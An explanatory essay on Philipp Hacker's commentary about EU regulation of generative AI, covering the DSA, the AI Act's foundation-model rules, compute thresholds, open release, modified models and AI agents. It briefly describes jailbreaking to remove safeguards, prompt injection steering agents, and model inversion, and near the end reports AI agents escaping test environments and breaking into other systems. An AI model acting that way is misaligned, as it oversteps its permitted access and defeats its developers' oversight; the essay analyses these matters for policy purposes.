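The authors make a more explicit exception for discrimination. They think it is too serious to leave to later users and that models should avoid discriminatory output in every use, "even on birthday cards". Developers would therefore have to audit their training data for misrepresentation of protected groups and take feasible steps to correct it. They could copy texts about nurses and doctors and swap the female and male names, so that the data includes both sexes in both jobs. A small company with carefully selected data would have to do less than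 a large one that scrapes social media. Swapping names is a fairly simple remedy for gender stereotypes about jobs, but it would not work as easily for prejudice about religion or disability, which often depends more on a text's content than on the names in it.

The data protection argument also concerns the model itself. In a *model inversion attack*, someone with access to a trained model reconstructs information from its training data, which may include personal details. Hacker and his co-authors say that developers need to address this risk to comply with the GDPR. The risk remains even when the model is used for something harmless. If it has memorised a stranger's address, it still contains that address when a parent only asks for an invitation.

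### The gap in the Digital Services Act

Hacker regarded disinformation, manipulation and hate speech as among the biggest challenges that large generative AI models pose. Experiments in early 2023 had shown that ChatGPT could produce a hate speech campaign, and the code to spread it, despite its safeguards. Hacker and his co-authors argued that the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law against illegal content online, did not cover chatbots.

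The DSA regulates intermediary services, including companies that provide internet access, store data temporarily or host content for users. Hosting is the closest match to ChatGPT, but a hosting service stores information that its users provide, as Facebook does with their posts. Someone who asks ChatGPT for an essay provides only the request, and the model generates the essay, so OpenAI creates content rather than hosting someone else's. The DSA applies if the user then posts the essay on a social network, but by then it may be too late to stop it from spreading. The DSA also generally does not cover closed groups on WhatsApp or Telegram.

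The paper proposes extending parts of the DSA to developers and deployers. Any user could report a harmful output. *Trusted flaggers*, such as NGOs or volunteer programmers registered with an authority, would actively look for prompts that get around the safeguards. They would send the prompt and the output to a contact point, and the company would have to deal with their reports first. Its engineers would then change the model or block the output, and check for easy ways around the fix. Developers of the largest models would also need a broader compliance system, with independent audits.

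Moderating a generative model is harder than moderating a social network. Facebook can delete a post, but a developer that blocks one prompt still has to deal with countless rewordings of it. If people have downloaded a model such as Stable Diffusion to their own computers, its developer can't change those copies.

The European Commission has since applied the DSA to ChatGPT, designating it a Very Large Online Search Engine rather than a hosting service on 31 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, reported that it was the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA and that OpenAI had until the end of November to comply. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function, according to Southern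 (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT could not do that when Hacker and his co-authors wrote their first drafts. In 2023, when OpenAI was about to give ChatGPT access to the web, Vermeulen and Lemoine proposed classifying it as a search engine. They note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that both the Commission and OpenAI have treated it as subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024.

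The DSA turned out to be more flexible than Hacker and his co-authors had argued. However, they had expected developers to build models into search engines and thought the DSA would then technically apply. They said it would still need changes to treat AI-generated content like user posts.

The designation closes only part of the gap. ChatGPT's search function now has duties on risk assessment, mitigation, independent audits, data access and transparency, which are close to what the paper proposed for the largest models. But the duties Vermeulen and Lemoine list do not include trusted flaggers or a procedure for reporting illegal content, which the DSA requires for online platforms and hosting services. Search is also only part of what people do with ChatGPT, and someone who asks it to write a hate speech campaign may not need the search function.

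### The case for regulating the model

Many AI researchers thought that the AI Act should put more of the burden on developers. In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (April 2023) argued that the law has to cover a model's development as well as its use. The AI Now Institute, a research group that helped lead the statement, says that more than 50 people and organisations joined them.

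The main argument of "Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models" is that some harms originate in the model itself, regardless of the application built on it. A model may produce hate speech against minorities or repeat phone numbers and medical documents from its training data. The developer can examine that data and how the model was tested, but a company that adapts the model usually can't. If the law regulates only applications, the developer can profit from a product while a smaller company is responsible for flaws it had no power to fix.

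They also reject the idea that a model is less risky because it has many uses, since one flaw can affect all of them. For the same reason, they oppose the Article 4c exception, comparing a disclaimer in the instructions to the privacy notices that fail to tell people how companies use their data. They praise the broad definition that Hacker criticises, because even a fairly ordinary statistical model that has little in common with ChatGPT can do serious harm if a hospital uses it to predict health risks or an agency uses it to allocate welfare benefits.

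Helberger and Diakopoulos take a position in between. They write that it is "too late" for the duties to begin only with a high-risk use, because biases and privacy violations in a model will already have spread to many applications. But they warn of over-regulation if every generative model counts as high-risk. They would create a separate "general-risk" category with its own rules, and make providers of very large models monitor systemic risks regularly, as the DSA already requires of the largest platforms.

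Hacker accepts part of this case and would make developers responsible for biased training data, for much the same reason that Gebru and colleagues give. They do not ask developers to plan for every possible use, and they doubt that any set of tests could show that a general-purpose model works in all of them. He and they mainly disagree about whether developers should have to assess and reduce the wider risks of their models.

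### From the first drafts to the Bundestag

In the drafts of early 2023, Hacker and colleagues wrote that regulation should focus on high-risk applications rather than the pre-trained model itself. In their March summary, they called it unrealistic to expect ChatGPT's developers to anticipate every risk in every high-risk use. They treated non-discrimination rules for developers as an exception.

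By May, the forthcoming conference paper, which Hacker quoted at length in his testimony, proposed three layers of rules instead. The first sets minimum standards for all models, the second applies the high-risk rules to high-risk uses, and the third covers cooperation between companies. The minimum standards include transparency, selected duties on training data, cybersecurity, sustainability and content moderation. Existing law, such as the GDPR, non-discrimination law and product liability, also applies to developers.

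This change is smaller than it seems. The January post had already proposed transparency and content moderation for all models, and the March summary included the data rules, though neither mentioned cybersecurity. The final version mainly adds an explicit statement that every model needs some rules of its own. It still leaves risk assessment and risk management to the second layer.

The Parliament disagreed on this point. Under the draft that its committees approved on 11 May 2023, developers of foundation models would have had to work with independent experts to assess and reduce the risks they could foresee. These included risks to democracy, the rule of law and the environment as well as to people's safety, health and fundamental rights. In Hacker's view, this in effect treated all foundation models as high-risk. He told the Bundestag that it would be "plain wrong" to classify them that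 way, and cited Helberger and Diakopoulos. They share his worry about over-regulation, but the monitoring they propose for very large models is close to what he was rejecting.

He did see a need to study systemic risks, but suggested that the AI Office, national regulators or specialised NGOs could do it. Gebru and colleagues' point about access complicates this suggestion, because an NGO knows even less about a model's training data than the companies that pay to use the model.

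Hacker was more positive about other parts of the Parliament's draft. He supported telling people when they are dealing with AI, and thought that disclosing copyrighted training material could help authors and artists enforce their rights. But he did not want a developer with 20 million training images to have to check the copyright status of each one. He thought it should be enough for the developer to list everything that might be protected and leave creators to decide whether to make a claim.

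Hacker's argument that the task is impossible is stronger against the Council's draft than against the Parliament's. Nobody can predict what might go wrong in every high-risk use of a chatbot, but a developer can test whether its model produces hate speech or reveals personal data even if it doesn't know who will use the model or for what. In May 2023, Hacker still wanted regulation to concentrate on immediate problems such as discrimination, data protection and liability, though he did not dismiss longer-term dangers. By December, he was calling for safety duties on all foundation models.

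## His commentary on the AI Act's rules for foundation models, 2023 to 2026

The EU's negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act during the night of 8 December 2023. A few weeks earlier, the Act had looked likely to leave out foundation models. France, Germany and Italy wanted their developers to follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules, with no penalties at first. Jascha Bareis called the idea "regulation-washing" and described a letter of 28 November in which AI experts warned the German government of a "historic failure". On 7 December, while the talks continued, Hacker told journalists at a Science Media Center briefing that the Act was in better shape than he would have thought two days before.

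The deal set two levels of duties. Every provider of a GPAI model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or ten trillion trillion calculations.

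Hacker responded within two days in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023), welcoming the stricter level but calling the minimum standards "a tiger too toothless". He wanted every developer of a foundation model to protect it against cyberattacks, have testers try to make it misbehave (*red teaming*), and run a system for preventing illegal output, including the trusted flaggers from his paper on ChatGPT. He also wanted independent researchers to have access to the models to check the companies' own safety tests.

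A later count supports his description. *Foundation Models and the EU AI Act*, a paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, found that 87% of the Act's 31 requirements for foundation model developers are disclosure duties, and that only one requires a developer to tell the public anything.

### One repair or a thousand

Hacker's main argument for stricter rules is the principle from law and economics that a duty should fall on the *least-cost avoider*, meaning whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose a model will write malware for anyone who asks, and a thousand firms build chatbots on it. Without rules for the developer, each firm has to find and block the problem itself, even though the developer could deal with it once for all of them.

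Earlier in 2023, Hacker had wanted the law to focus on risky applications. The two positions are consistent if the flaw is the same in every application, as with malware. The argument is weaker for a CV-sorting tool, because much depends on how the employer uses the rankings, and the developer may not be the one able to prevent harm most cheaply.

Hacker cited a study by The Future Society, a think tank, to address whether the extra duties would drive developers away. It estimated that compliance would cost about 1% of total development costs for models of around 10^24 FLOP. A company that spends €50 million on such a model would pay about €500,000, which Hacker thought even smaller European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha could afford. But he wanted red teaming for all foundation models, including much smaller ones. Some testing costs are the same regardless of a model's size,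 so compliance could cost well over 1% of the development costs of a cheap model.

He also wanted to lower the systemic-risk threshold to 10^24 FLOP. As far as he knew, only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and one or two other models exceeded 10^25 at the time. The lower figure would have covered GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard. The Commission could have made this change without reopening the Act, but the threshold is still 10^25.

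A lower threshold does not remove the doubts about measuring risk by computation. Two days after the deal, Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, a model that anyone could download. In *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Hacker noted that it matched or beat GPT-3.5 on many benchmarks despite being much smaller, and he took this as a reason to regulate smaller models. Mixtral's performance is also a reason to distrust any fixed threshold, because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computation.

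*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* points to two problems with measuring capability directly. Benchmarking methods are uncertain, and it is difficult to match systemic risk with high capability. A compute threshold at least gives the developer a number to check before release, though it works better as a trigger for closer review than as a measure of danger.

### The ban on open release

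In the spring of 2023, Hacker worried that the Council's draft would drive developers of open-source models, which people can download and change, out of the market. His most restrictive proposal, in December, was to prohibit the full open release of models above roughly 10^23 FLOP. Companies would keep such models on their own servers and let customers use them there, a setup he calls hosted access.

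Hacker accepted that open models counteract monopolies, but thought their risks outweigh this benefit once a model is powerful enough. His reason was that anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safety features, sometimes by accident. The developer of a hosted model can monitor its use and cut off a customer who tries to write malware or make a chemical weapon.

Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* makes the opposite case. The company, known for Stable Diffusion, wanted the Act to encourage independent researchers and everyday developers to share free models, while keeping strict oversight for commercial releases and "AI systems of concern". This protects small projects but does not answer Hacker's point that safeguards can be removed, since a criminal can download a non-commercial model too.

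Hacker's figures are somewhat inconsistent. In his statement, he asks for minimum standards for open models at 10^24 FLOP, although his proposed ban would already have kept those models off the internet. The blog post gives 10^23 FLOP or performance equal to GPT-3.5 as alternative limits, but elsewhere it places ChatGPT at around 10^24 FLOP. He offered the numbers as examples, and they are best read as a rough indication of where he wanted to start.

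Hacker's limit no longer works as a rule for 2026. People have long since downloaded open models much stronger than GPT-3.5, and a European ban could not recall the copies. If the limit applied today, hardly any general-purpose model could be fully open. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) cites Commission guidelines from July 2025 that use 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose in the first place.

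The concern behind the ban has held up better than its numerical limit. Hacker wanted the ban to last "at least until we better understand how to engineer safety features into the models", so he could raise the limit without abandoning his argument. The agents paper does not revisit the question.

### When a modified model becomes a new one

Most companies that work with foundation models adapt somebody else's. In 2023, Hacker wanted the law to presume that a company that only fine-tunes a model does not have the duties of a GPAI model provider. In 2025, he and Matthias Holweg, of Oxford's Saïd Business School, worked out when a company should lose this protection.

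Hacker and Holweg published their article on modifying AI models in *Computer Law & Security Review* in December 2025. As *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) summarises, they divide modifications into insubstantial and substantial ones. Insubstantial modifications include writing a system prompt (standing instructions for the model), minor fine-tuning, and connecting the model to a collection of documents it can search. Substantial ones include major fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback (training the model on ratings of its answers), and jailbreaking (getting around its safeguards).

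Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a GPAI model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Hacker and Holweg add a second route, by which a company below that threshold can become a provider if an assessment shows that the modification has significantly changed the model's risks.

The table shows how both tests apply to four hypothetical modifications of a model that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A third of that is 10^24 FLOP.

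| Modification | Computation used | Share of the original | Provider under the one-third rule? | Provider under Hacker and Holweg's test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital lets the model search its guidelines | No further training | 0% | No | No |
| A software firm fine-tunes it on medical texts | 5 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.7% | No | Only if the risks change significantly |
| A firm fine-tunes it to remove its safeguards | 3 × 10^20 FLOP | 0.01% | No | Probably yes |
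| A developer retrains it on a huge new dataset | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 40% | Yes | Yes |

Computation alone is a poor test, as the third row shows. Removing the safeguards takes one ten-thousandth of the original computation, but it may change the risk more than anything else in the table.

In practice, the gap between the two approaches may be smaller. The law firm CMS calls the one-third threshold "indicative" in *General-purpose AI models*. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, the underlying question is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly. A regulator could therefore disregard the threshold in an extreme case. The threshold is still easier for an honest small firm to apply, because the firm can look up how much computing time it bought but may lack the expertise to judge whether a risk has changed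 significantly.

A firm that does become a provider need not document the whole model again. According to CMS, the firm adds its new data sources and methods to the original provider's documentation.

The answer can also affect compensation. The revised PLD treats a company as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market. If courts interpreted the two laws the same way, the firm in the third row would take on the AI Act's duties and also be liable for injuries that the defective model causes. If they interpreted them differently, a firm could be a new manufacturer under the PLD without being a new provider under the AI Act, or the reverse.

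### Agents as systems

An AI agent is software that plans the steps towards a goal and carries them out with other programs. It might compare flights, choose one and pay for it. Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act already covers agents as AI systems. An agent is more than a model, which is only a trained mathematical function, because it also has tools, an interface and access to other software. In 2023, Hacker complained that the Act's definition of an AI system was so broad that it might include the sum function in a spreadsheet. In 2026, he and Holweg write that the definition's reference to autonomy seems "almost tailor-made for agents".

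The duties then depend on what the agent does. One that books restaurant tables has to identify itself as AI if it chats directly with a person, but not if it uses an automated booking site. One that manages job applications can be high-risk. A general-purpose agent is not high-risk merely because someone could use it for hiring. But if the supermarket chain from earlier uses one to rank applicants, the chain becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

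The chain must then show, among other things, that the training data were suitable, although another company trained the model. The Act gives new providers a right to cooperation from the original system provider, but the negotiators removed developers of GPAI models from this rule. Hacker and Holweg say this makes compliance "almost impossible" and want to put the developers back in. They also mention a separate rule that requires model developers to give system providers enough information to meet their duties. The gap may therefore be narrower than they suggest, though this rule would help little if the developer decides how much information is enough.

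They take the point about cooperation from Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Jana Costas wrote the empirical part, and Hacker and Robert Kilian wrote the part on law and policy. The three also published the study as a white paper in October 2025, a month before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. Hacker and colleagues describe the AI Act as part of a decade of European digital laws that already included the GDPR, the DSA and the Cyber Resilience Act.

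Extending the duty to cooperate would lengthen the Act but make it easier for the supermarket chain to comply. The Omnibus's later deadlines do not help the chain get information about the training data, although its supporters, as Raposo notes, spoke of "simplification" and "burden reduction".

Hacker and Holweg also want rules on how often a person must review a high-risk agent's work, how much of it they must check and what they must record. An agent may handle many tasks at once, faster than anyone can follow. They propose that the AI Act treat a doctor's use of a general chatbot for diagnosis as high-risk, even if the chatbot doesn't count as a medical device. It may not count as one because European case law on medical devices looks at what the manufacturer intended.

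### Whether agents need a law of their own

The least-cost-avoider argument also applies to what Hacker and Holweg call base agents, which are general agents that many companies could build into their own products. One of their examples is a coding agent that writes security updates and installs them on laptops around the world. Its mistakes could affect millions of people, but this use is not on the Act's high-risk list. If the underlying model is small enough, the systemic-risk duties do not apply either. Regulating the agent once would cost less than leaving every customer to find its faults.

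They nevertheless see "no major urgency" for reform. They argue that most of the risk comes from the underlying model, whose developer already has duties. Cybersecurity law and product liability cover part of the rest, and another set of rules would burden the many small firms that build agents. They would revisit the question when the Act comes up for review.

Others are more concerned. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the Act is designed for risks that can be identified in advance and traced to a particular model or system. An agent's risks often appear only when someone gives it new tools or a new task. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* gives the example of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and the agent follows them. The Act's list of attacks that system providers must guard against does not mention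 prompt injection.

The coding agent is a harder case for Hacker and Holweg than they acknowledge. They concede that neither the rules for systems nor those for models adequately cover its risks. Product liability would help only after the damage was done, and their own example involves a small model, whose developer may not already have systemic-risk duties. Their argument for waiting is strongest where a large developer supplies both the model and the agent.

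### Contracts made by agents

An AI agent that can buy a flight can also make a bad deal. The AI Act has no rule on whether the agent's owner must honour such a deal, and national contract laws differ on mistakes. Hacker and Holweg propose common European rules, which companies might be able to opt into. Under these rules, a contract would be valid even if no human had looked at it, and it would normally bind whoever deployed the agent.

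Hacker and Holweg suggest barring AI agents from some transactions, or requiring extra safeguards, for sales of a company's core assets, changes to its corporate structure and commitments above a set value, for example €1 million. German law already limits human representatives in a similar way. For instance, a general commercial agent cannot sell the whole business. The case for such limits is stronger with software, because a prompt injection could trick an agent into a ruinous contract within seconds.

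Below these limits, a "traffic light" would show which of several standard levels of authority an agent's owner had chosen in advance. People would see it as a colour, and other agents would read it as data. A seller who neither knew nor should have known about a private limit could still enforce a contract that exceeded it, such as one for €15,000 when the company had privately told its agent to spend no more than €10,000.

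Hacker and Holweg's example is Air Canada, whose chatbot misinformed a passenger about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. Under their proposal, the chatbot could have signalled that it had authority to give information and sell ordinary tickets, but not to grant discounts. Any discount it promised would then have been void. The airline might still have been liable, because the tribunal based its decision on negligent misinformation rather than on a contract. The chatbot would still have had authority to inform customers, so a passenger could still complain that the information was wrong.

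### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to the most advanced models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluating them had 36 staff. In 2023, Hacker had argued for letting outside researchers test the models as well, partly because regulators are "notoriously resource-constrained", and the size of the unit strengthens his argument.

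The first big test of the powers came quickly. Days before they took effect, an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other systems.

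These cases bear on Hacker and Holweg's judgement in April 2026 that reform was not urgent. The systemic-risk rules are aimed at companies that develop the models themselves, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. If the Commission can apply those rules in these cases, that supports the view that the existing Act reaches the most dangerous agents.

The companies may be able to argue that the Act's exemption for research covers what happens during testing. Hacker called the boundaries of this exemption "somewhat ambiguous" in his 2023 statement, but he was thinking of academics who publish their models online. He wanted other researchers to be able to check such work, without letting publication become a way around the safety rules. His statement did not address agents that escape from a company's own tests.
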